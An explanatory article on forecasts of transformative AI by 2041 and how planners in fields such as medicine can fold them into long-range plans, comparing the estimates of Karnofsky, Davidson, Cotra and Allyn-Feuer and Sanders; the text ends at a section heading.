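# The chance of transformative AI within fifteen years, and what it means for planning in other fields

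## What counts as transformative AI, and how a forecast of it enters a plan

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is at least comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. This matters well outside the field of AI because TAI might also speed the arrival of new drugs, cheaper foods or ways of breaking codes, and the people who work on those things make plans that run for ten or twenty years. Fifteen years from December 2026 is the end of 2041, about as far ahead as many such plans reach. How useful a TAI forecast is to a planner depends on which event the forecaster had in mind and how much must still happen between that event and a result in the planner's own field.

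### Effects and abilities

The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave the rough definition above and a more detailed one, under which an AI qualifies if it passes any of three tests. The first is that it can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives a transition of that size. The second is that it can perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is that it is itself the technology behind the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

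Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the comparison with the industrial revolution implies. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

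It is easier to convey how large a change transformative AI would bring than to define what would qualify, though. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would count as change "comparable to the industrial revolution", and nobody has fully answered the objection. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), offers some rough markers: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. An observer could at least try to measure the last two.

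Most other terms describe what a machine can do, not its effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all mental work, but forecasters set the threshold differently. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets it at AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has forecast AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is much harder to achieve. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 22.3% of 103 AI researchers surveyed in October 2026 said AGI already exists, where AGI meant AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. It would be much harder to argue that a second industrial revolution has already happened.

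The research project AI Impacts uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in a long-running series of surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they instruct respondents: "Think feasibility, not adoption." Small changes of wording matter a lot, because when the surveyors ask about every occupation instead of every task, respondents give dates that are decades later. In the latest round the difference was 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

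Either HLMI or TAI could exist without the other. AI that was superhuman only at designing experiments might transform the world while failing at many ordinary jobs, and Karnofsky defined TAI by its effects partly to allow for that. A laboratory could also have HLMI running on its servers before much had changed outside. A forecast date for one is therefore only a rough guide to the date for the other.

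### AI that automates research

Transformative AI should matter to a chemist or a crop scientist mainly because of PASTA, the "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" that Karnofsky described in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). PASTA is AI, whether one system or many, that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It may well be narrower than AGI.

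The argument starts from the premise that new technology comes from people having ideas, and the number of people grows slowly. Computers already help, but as long as some of the work needs a human, the supply of humans limits the pace. PASTA would remove that limit, because an operator can copy software and run it faster. Some of the copies could then look for cheaper ways to make more copies, which would produce still more ideas. If this loop works, research speeds up in every field where the supply of thinking limits progress.

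Karnofsky came to regard that condition as the weakest part of the case, and wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"* that automating 99% of research might achieve far less than automating all of it. AI might propose experiments without being able to run them, or run them and fail to get regulatory clearance. The remaining 1% would then be a bottleneck, limiting the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Karnofsky's reply is that fully automating a small set of activities could be enough for explosive growth, namely making better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. The reply may hold for the world economy, but it is less useful to a planner in medicine, because growth in those industries does not shorten the time doctors must follow a patient.

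AI researchers seem to share some of this caution, even about machines better than people at every task. Grace and colleagues asked them to suppose that such machines (HLMI) had arrived, and to judge how likely it was that technological progress would have sped up dramatically. The median answer was 20% for two years after HLMI and 80% for thirty years after.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when an AI milestone will be reached. It is most useful as a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone will have been reached by then. Researchers usually present the AI Impacts results this way, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. A forecaster may also publish just a few points on the curve, as Karnofsky did in *AI Timelines* (2021), where the first was a probability of more than 10% by 2036.

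The median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. People often hear it as a due date, which can be misleading because the probability may be spread over decades. On Kokotajlo's curve, which Ord reproduces in the Forethought essay, the single most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Curves of this kind have a long right tail because AI cannot arrive earlier than now but can arrive very late. Ord's own curve for TAI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away.

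So a late median is compatible with a substantial chance of early arrival. Suppose a forecaster's median is the end of 2045, nineteen years from now, and they think the chance is the same in every year until TAI arrives. That implies a yearly chance of about 3.6% and a 42% chance of TAI by the end of 2041. A more confident forecaster, with the same median but 80% of the probability between 2039 and 2054, would still put roughly 21% on arrival by the end of 2041, assuming the usual right-skewed distribution. Anyone who plans as though TAI won't arrive before 2045 is ignoring a chance of between one in five and two in five that it arrives by the end of 2041.

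### From a forecast to a plan

Let B be a breakthrough that a planner cares about, such as an effective drug for a certain disease, and let p be the probability of TAI by the end of 2041. The chance of B by the same date is

P(B) = p × P(B given TAI) + (1 − p) × P(B given no TAI)

The two conditional forecasts, one assuming that TAI arrives in the window and the other that it does not, cover every possibility, so the planner can average them with weights p and 1 − p. To use invented numbers, if p is 0.4 and the chance of B is 0.5 with TAI and 0.1 without it, then P(B) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. A planner who ignored TAI would have estimated 0.10, and one who took it for granted would have estimated 0.50.

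Arguments about AI tend to be about p, but another number often matters more. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the overall chance of B from 0.26 to 0.34. If p stays at 0.4 but the chance of B given TAI drops from 0.5 to 0.2, because the drug needs long trials, the overall chance falls to 0.14.

The formula also goes wrong if its terms use different definitions of TAI. If TAI is defined by its effects, the definition already includes part of the success, so p should be lower and the chance of B given TAI higher. If it is defined by ability, that success still has to be forecast, and p depends on how much ability the definition requires. Karnofsky notes that HLMI requires at least as much as PASTA, so a planner who took p from a survey about HLMI and the conditional forecast from an essay about PASTA would probably set p somewhat too low. AI can also keep advancing in the "no TAI" case. It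 has already disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, without a second industrial revolution.

Economists have begun to make conditional forecasts of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records of accuracy, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults had or wanted a job. According to figures in the trade magazine HCAMag, the forecasts for 2050 were 59.2% if AI progress is slow, 57.0% if it is moderate and 55.0% if it is rapid. Under rapid progress, the 10th percentile was 45.5% and the 90th was 61.0%. That 15.5-point range is more than three times the 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid forecasts, so even a planner who knew how fast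 AI would advance would still be quite unsure what share of adults would have or want a job.

### Why the date matters as well

There is a lag between the arrival of TAI and the use of a given product or result that comes from it. For example, TAI that arrives in November 2041 will not have cured any disease by December. If the lag is L years, only TAI that arrives by 2041 − L can help within the window.

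The example of the hypothetical forecaster with a 2045 median illustrates the size of this reduction. Suppose again that the chance of B is 0.5 if TAI comes early enough and 0.1 otherwise.

| Lag | TAI must arrive by the end of | Chance of that | Chance of B by the end of 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2041 | 42% | 27% |
| 5 years | 2036 | 31% | 22% |
| 10 years | 2031 | 17% | 17% |
| 15 years | 2026 | 0% | 10% |

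With a lag of ten years, well over half of the benefit from TAI has gone, although the forecast of TAI itself is unchanged.

Real lags are uncertain too. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the lag between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them will be under three years, and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. On those figures, if AI gained that ability in 2031, it would have a 50% chance of doing half of all knowledge work by 2041. If it gained the ability in 2038, the chance would be only 25%. Alexander's comparison is the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most of them. AI might spread faster because it can do much of its own installation, but regulation could slow it down.

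In 80,000 Hours' interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord sees a further source of delay. He compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who still lacks experience, contacts and other people's trust. It might need anywhere from six months to twenty years before it could do a senior job, depending on the job. Many copies can pool what they learn, but they cannot learn from a business cycle until it happens.

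The date when TAI arrives also affects projects that do not need AI, since TAI may make them obsolete. Ord thinks a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value this way. That loss matters, but it is small if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as any quicker one.

### Found, available, widely used

"A breakthrough by 2041" can refer to three different events. First, someone finds a result, such as a molecule that works or a proof that holds. Later, a product becomes available to buyers or patients. Later still, it may be widely used. For a mathematician, usually only the first event matters. Someone guarding secrets has to worry as soon as an attack on their encryption exists, even if its finder tells nobody. A hospital needs the drug to be available. A new food does little for farm animals or the climate until many people eat it in place of meat.

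Each event has its own lag, and so its own deadline for TAI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers find a result two years after TAI arrives, the product takes six more years to reach the market, and wide use takes another seven. TAI would have to arrive by 2039 for the finding to fall inside the window, by 2033 for the product, and by the end of 2026 for wide use. The forecaster with the 2045 median would give TAI a 38% chance of arriving in time for the finding, a 23% chance for the product and no chance for wide use.

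## Karnofsky's 2021 forecast of more than 10% by 2036

A planner who needs a value for p, the chance of TAI within the fifteen-year window, could start with Karnofsky's 2021 estimates of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He first gave the 2036 figure in 2016 as a personal guess about the next twenty years. Open Philanthropy, where he was co-chief executive, then spent several years producing reports that could have shown the guess to be wrong. He based the 2021 estimates on his overall reading of those reports.

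Three lines of evidence included estimates of timing. One was a survey of AI researchers, which Karnofsky read as implying about 20% by 2036. The others were reports by his colleagues Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Davidson used almost no information about AI except how long people have been trying to build it. Cotra tried to estimate how much computation building it would take and when someone could afford that much.

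### Davidson's prior from past failure

A prior is the probability someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) looked for a reasonable prior by imagining a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began at a conference at Dartmouth College. Every year since, this person has received a note on how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson counted AGI as built once one or more programs could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

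The method descends from Pierre-Simon Laplace's estimate of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, assumed at the start that every value of that chance was equally plausible, and arrived at (N + 1)/(N + 2). For AI, each trial is a year of research, and all 64 up to 2020 failed. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project.

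Davidson's remedy was to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. Write it as 1/(1 + b), so that a larger b means a problem that looked harder at the outset (Laplace's rule has b = 1). After n failed years, the chance of failing again in the next year is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). Multiply these fractions together for m years in a row and nearly everything cancels, leaving (b + n)/(b + n + m) as the chance of failing throughout. The chance of success is the rest:

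P(success in the next m years) = m / (b + n + m)

Davidson's preferred first-year chance was about 1 in 300, so b = 299. For the years 2021 to 2036, n = 64 and m = 16, and the formula gives 16/379, or about 4%. For the fifteen years from the end of 2026, n = 70 and m = 15, which gives 15/384, or 3.9%. The six extra years of failure hardly matter, because someone who thought at the start that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years learns little from six more years without it.

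The result therefore depends almost entirely on the 1 in 300 figure, and Davidson acknowledged that the support for it is weak. He relied most on a list of eleven ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had set out to achieve, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of success in the first century, which corresponds to 1 in 300. Notable mathematical conjectures, for which he had the best data, had been resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, but he doubted that proving a conjecture was much like building AGI. He thought any first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 was reasonable, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%.

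The estimate rose above this simplest case mainly because Davidson also measured effort in a different way. A year of AI research in the 2030s will contain far more work than a year in the 1960s, so he tried counting each fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years as a trial. He assumed that the number of researchers would grow by 11% a year, which would make the total effort by 2036 about five times what it was in 2020. This raised the central figure to 8%. Counting increases in the computation behind the largest AI systems raised it to 15%, partly because Davidson gave half the weight in that calculation to a later starting date, around 2000, when enough computation to run a human brain first became affordable.

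In his overall estimate, he gave equal initial weight to calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and set aside 10% for the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. This put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 (1% to 18%, depending on the inputs), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

With b = 299, the formula gives a lower probability for the fifteen years after 2026 (3.9%) than for the fifteen years after 1976 (4.5%), although AI improved enormously in between. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close AI is to AGI, and listed the omission as a weakness. In 2021 he thought it made the near-term probabilities too high because AI was then so far from AGI, but by now it more likely makes them too low.

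A reader made a blunter objection in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI. The reader argued that research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate, and called the approach useless. Davidson had anticipated part of this. The formula can be used just to spread belief over the total effort AGI might need, whether or not research consists of trials. He also tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these agreed with the simple version to within a factor of two. This is a fair defence of the shape of the curve, but it doesn't justify the choice of 1 in 300.

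The report's most durable result is that seventy years without AGI are poor evidence that the next fifteen will also pass without it. Within Davidson's framework, anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have believed, before research started, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. A sceptic can still reach a lower number, but needs evidence about AI itself.

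### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually known as Bio Anchors, uses the kind of evidence that Davidson left out. It estimates how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford it.

Cotra's first step was to estimate the size of a transformative model. She assumed it would need to perform roughly as much computation as a brain, and adapted an estimate of that amount by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher.

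The next step is to estimate the computation needed to train it. A model learns by trial and error, so the total is the computation needed to run it for one second, times the length of each try in seconds, times the number of tries. Bigger models need more tries, and in the 2020 report the number grew as N^0.8, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model. A model ten times as big therefore needs about six times as many tries and, since each try also takes ten times as much computation, about 63 times the computation in total. The length of a try matters even more. A model that predicts the next word can be scored within a second or so, but one that learns to manage a long project might have to work for days or months first. Going from one second to a thousand multiplies the computation by a thousand.

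Nobody knew how long each try would need to be, so Cotra spread the probability over several estimates of the computation required, called "anchors". The lowest was the computation that one human brain performs while growing up, and others were based on tries of various lengths. The highest was all the computation that animal brains have performed over evolutionary history, on the assumption that researchers would have to repeat the work of natural selection.

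Cotra then forecast how much computation a developer could buy, which depends on the price of computing and on how much a company would spend on a single training run. She expected the price to halve about every two and a half years. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for the same result. Finally, she compared the computation required with what a developer could afford in each year. If 30% of the probability lies on requirements that a developer could afford in 2040, the chance that transformative AI is affordable by then is 30%, before adjusting for the possibility that the methods of 2020 don't work at any realistic scale.

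Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* later summarised the output as about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Other inputs that Cotra considered defensible gave probabilities from 2% to 45% by 2036, and medians from 2040 to 2090.

### How the forecast has aged

By 2026, some of the inputs could be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by Scott Alexander, draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra had expected the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. Her forecasts of spending and prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became three times as efficient each year. That input accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale.

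A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. In 2020 the largest language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, and Alexander puts the gap still to cross at about twelve powers of ten. At 3.6 times a year, that takes 22 years and ends in 2042. At 10.7 times a year it takes 12 years and ends in 2032. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because spending cannot keep growing at the pace of a boom.)

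Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress was understandable. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened that to two and a half years, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but cannot yet aim at a transformative model. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard problems, where more improvements remain. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this component.

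In a 2023 version of the model, Davidson let AI speed up its own development. When Crox put the measured growth rates into that version, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander counts this in the framework's favour, since 2030 is close to what many people now expect. This is a weak test because those expectations may owe something to similar forecasts, and because nobody has yet built a transformative model, so the computation it needs remains a guess. However, the guess that tries of a few seconds would be enough was wrong, because AI can already do most tasks that take a person that long and is not yet transformative.

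Some critics had anticipated the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on a couple of rough guesses, chiefly that computing would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the algorithm forecast only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He expected that if existing techniques were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would invent better ones first. Nobody has, but existing techniques have improved so quickly that his preference for an earlier date looks right anyway.

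Cotra had already revised her own forecast by then. In the 2022 update she gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Much of the change came from requiring less of the AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough. For example, if the field were ten years from building an AI scientist, AI developers that made it ten times as fast would cut that to one year. She had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as the report assumed, another reason for earlier dates. New research showing that large models need more training data than she had allowed for was a reason for later ones.

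Commenters on the update questioned the shape of the new curve, which rises by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then by only 1 point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that spending on training would have to slow eventually, but admitted she might smooth the numbers if she thought about them longer. One commenter raised a more serious problem, which was that the forecast left out regulation. Governments can control the few factories that make advanced chips, and if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, the forecast would look badly wrong.

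The last column of the table restates each estimate as of December 2026 so that planners can compare them. It assumes a constant yearly chance of TAI between each forecaster's published dates and drops the years that have passed without it. It doesn't account for anything else people have learned about AI since the forecasts were published.

| Forecast | By 2036 | Even odds by | Implied chance for 2027 to 2041 |
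|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | 8% | after 2100 | 6% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | more than 10% | about 2060 | 18% or more |
| Cotra, 2020 | about 15% | about 2050 | 25% |
| Cotra, 2022 | 35% | about 2040 | 46% |

A drug with a 50% chance of existing by 2041 with TAI and a 10% chance without it would have an overall chance of 12% using Davidson's figure and 28% using Cotra's later one, before allowing for any lag. Davidson's figure deserves the least weight of the four as a forecast, because he meant it as a starting point for others to add evidence to.

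### The burden of proof

Many people first find these dates too wild to take seriously without overwhelming evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Karnofsky tries to turn that reaction into an argument. A founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain what is special about this startup when so many others have failed. Karnofsky asks whether an equally simple comparison makes TAI this century look very unlikely.

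One possible prior comes from counting centuries. Karnofsky claimed a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future together run to between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the chance that any given one is the most important is at most 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky replies that civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and that people alive now may be among the earliest who will ever live. He says this raises the estimate to roughly 1 in 1,000, which he admits is still about a hundred times too low. He adds that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that AI research is less than a century old. Those are good reasons to think the century unusual, but he doesn't calculate how much they raise the estimate. A planner in medicine can ignore most of this dispute, because the "most important century"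 claim requires both TAI and a lasting change in who or what controls the future, and only the chance of TAI matters for the planner's purposes.

Economic growth is a more relevant comparison. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two hundred years, while AI that automates research might push growth to 100% a year or more. If such AI were close, one might expect growth to be picking up already. Karnofsky finds this argument reasonable, and says it makes him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. He replies that growth has sped up over the longer run of history, and that the steady rate of the last two centuries may be a pause. An Open Philanthropy extrapolation of the long trend puts the start of explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Even if one accepts that extrapolation, those dates fall after the fifteen-year window ends in 2041, so it gives little support to a high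 probability within the window.

The history that Karnofsky cites contains one wave of failed forecasts of human-level AI, not the many that people often claim. Expectations were too high between 1956 and 1973, but few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after that. The boom of the early 1980s was about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks. One wave of failures is weaker evidence against today's forecasts than a long series would be, although it is also a small sample from which to conclude that forecasters have improved.

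The remaining objection is that there is no expert consensus. Karnofsky accepts that the discussion is small and insular, and that no established field studies when TAI will arrive. AI researchers know part of the answer, but he compares relying on them alone to asking solar-energy companies to forecast climate change. A sceptic might want to wait until hundreds of specialists have examined the claim and agree with it. Karnofsky replies that TAI could arrive before then, and that people are more likely to find flaws in the claim if they take it seriously enough to attack it. This is a persuasive case for preparing, but it doesn't settle whether to prepare for a 10% chance or a 40% one.

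### A range of defensible dates

In 2022 a small group of outside readers red-teamed Karnofsky's 2021 estimate, meaning they looked for faults in it. They concluded that he had read the underlying reports correctly and that his probabilities were consistent with them. The simple average of the survey (20%), Cotra (15%) and Davidson (8%) is about 14% by 2036, which fits "more than 10%".

The critics objected to how Karnofsky got from the reports to the estimate. He never said how much weight he gave each source. Six of the nine pieces he listed came from Open Philanthropy, so they were less independent than a list of nine suggests. The sources' definitions were also at least as demanding as PASTA, which made the estimate too low, and Karnofsky called this effect minor without saying why. The critics were right to want a reason, since Cotra's median moved by about ten years in 2022, largely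 because she adopted a less demanding definition.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes that nobody is likely to build TAI the way Bio Anchors models it, through one gigantic run of blind trial and error, and that computation is probably not the only obstacle. Suitable training data might be very hard to get, or a breakthrough might make most of the computation unnecessary. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Bio Anchors leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter. He therefore uses it to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could defend.

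| TAI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two thirds | one third to 90% |

Karnofsky bases his estimate for 2060 on the projection that developers will by then be able to afford almost any training run that anyone has thought necessary, and will have had forty years to deal with the other obstacles. He says he would be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would take that to mean 60% or 65%, but here he subtracts 10 or 15 points to account for the burden of proof. He can describe concrete ways TAI might arrive by 2036, but each requires several uncertain things to go right. For instance, if models need long attempts to learn long tasks, developers probably won't have enough computation by 2036.

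These ranges are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. The floor of 10% for 2036 assumes that nothing outside the model, such as regulation or a shortage of data, is likely enough to push the figure lower. In 2023, Ari Allen and Ted Sanders multiplied together the probabilities of overcoming such obstacles and forecast a chance of less than 1% by 2043. Crox corrected the growth rates and obtained a median of 2030, which challenges the ceiling because it implies a chance of more than 50% by 2036. Karnofsky could not sympathise with that view in 2021.

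### What Karnofsky and Cotra have said since

Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded that July, he said that people may be about to create the second species ever able to transform the world and make its own technology, and that they are racing towards it about as recklessly as they could. These remarks describe the stakes and should not be read as an updated probability by 2036. His wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him a large financial interest in its success and is a reason for some caution about his view of the industry.

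Cotra has been more specific about dates. In an interview recorded in October 2025 and published as Wiblin's *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...* (2026), she expected that in the early 2030s AI would become better than the best human experts at any task done remotely by computer. She thought that within another year or two AI might be running chip factories and gathering raw materials without human labour. The second milestone is much closer to a transformation of the economy than the first, which is about ability.

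Cotra's near-term forecasts have since proved too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The figure was then about five hours. By late February, METR, the AI testing organisation where she now works, estimated that a new model had reached about twelve hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she raised her guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours.

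In the same post, she gave a 10% chance of AI research being fully automated during 2026, meaning that a company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by only a quarter. She thought this was much more likely to happen within three to five years, but warned that AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity. If it happened in 2031, at the end of that period, and quickly led to wider effects, about ten years of the window would remain for clinical trials, factories and everything else that has to follow.

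## Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 forecast of less than 1% by 2043

Karnofsky could not sympathise with any probability below 10% by 2036. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a probability of 0.4%, even with almost seven more years. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with good results in several forecasting tournaments. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges' probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45%.

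The contest was about AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI. They set human cost at $25 an hour, and the AI's cost must stay within that, including computation, a share of the training bill and a robot body if the work needs one. They also require such AI to be at work on a large scale by 1 January 2043, a year after the fifteen-year window closes.

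Much that other forecasters would call transformative fails this test. Sanders and Allen give the example of an AI that is as intelligent as people and writes well-cited scientific papers but takes enormous computing resources to run. A company looking for a drug might pay $10,000 an hour for that. So a planner who used 0.4% as p would need to assign a fairly high probability to a breakthrough without TAI, because that case would include AI scientists that are merely too expensive to replace most workers.

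### The ten steps

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
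| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

For the first step, Sanders and Allen looked at how AI had done on easier problems. They collected 31 dated predictions about self-driving cars, going back to 1940, and 27 had already proved too optimistic. Radiologists were still in short supply seven years after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

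The second step is for AGI to learn skilled work faster than people do. People learn most of it by doing it and correcting their mistakes, and for complex jobs this takes 20 to 30 years from birth. Faster computers don't necessarily help, because an AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving after each, needs as long as a human chef does. AGI that appeared in the late 2030s and had to learn this way would still be in training in 2043. Better simulations, or many copies that pool their experience, could shorten the process, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that either would work soon enough across a whole economy.

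### Is it fair to multiply?

Multiplying the probabilities is correct in principle. The chance that several steps all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on, even if the steps are closely related. Multiplying can also correct people's tendency to find a detailed story plausible without noticing how many things must go right for it to happen.

The problem with this method is that multiplying a long chain of probabilities almost always gives a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall chance of 11%. For an even chance overall, the steps have to average about 93%, and few forecasters would feel able to give ten steps probabilities that high for a technology nobody has built.

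It is also hard to adjust the probability of each step fully for the success of earlier ones. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI is a tractable problem. If it is, each of five technical steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. The chance that all five succeed is then 30%. Multiplying the steps' separate 50% chances gives only 3%, because it ignores that success at the first step is strong evidence that the problem is tractable. Once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of success is 82% for the second step and 90% for the fifth.

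Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this charge and deny it. Their figures for chips and power are much higher than they would have been without the assumption that AGI was on its way. They add that the same assumption lowers some other figures, because governments would be more likely to regulate, and rival powers to go to war, if AGI were close.

This answer works well for those steps but poorly for the 16% on cost. The cost step assumes that somebody has already invented AGI and trained it quickly, and researchers normally learn that an algorithm works by running it. Yet the cost estimate puts half its probability on AGI that needs more computation than a human brain, which by Sanders and Allen's figures meant millions of dollars an hour or more with 2023 chips. AGI in much of that range would be too expensive even to develop. Excluding the whole range would roughly double the step's probability,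 to 31%.

The order of the steps causes a smaller problem. War comes after chip production in the list, although a war would delay AGI mainly by stopping chip production. If the factories have already delivered the chips, most of that danger has passed. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that other orders might make more sense, but doesn't pursue the matter. The order can't change the result much, because removing the last five steps only raises the total to 1.1%.

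A chain of required steps also misses any route to AGI that skips one of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept the steps generic and that their only firm commitment is that AGI will run on silicon transistors. That commitment seems safe, because the quickest of the six major transistor improvements they examined took about 12 years to go from prototype to mass production. A complete replacement for the transistor would almost certainly come too late for AGI by 2043.

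The requirement for robots is easier to drop. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that about 90% of workers earn less than $25 an hour and that only a small minority of jobs both pay more and are done entirely by computer, so AI without a body would replace few people. But AI that only did research, such as Karnofsky's PASTA, could change the world. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt it would do so by 2043, because it would probably arrive late and would still need factories and power plants to be built. They invite anyone who thinks robots are unnecessary to assign that step a probability of 100%.

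### What an hour of AI work costs

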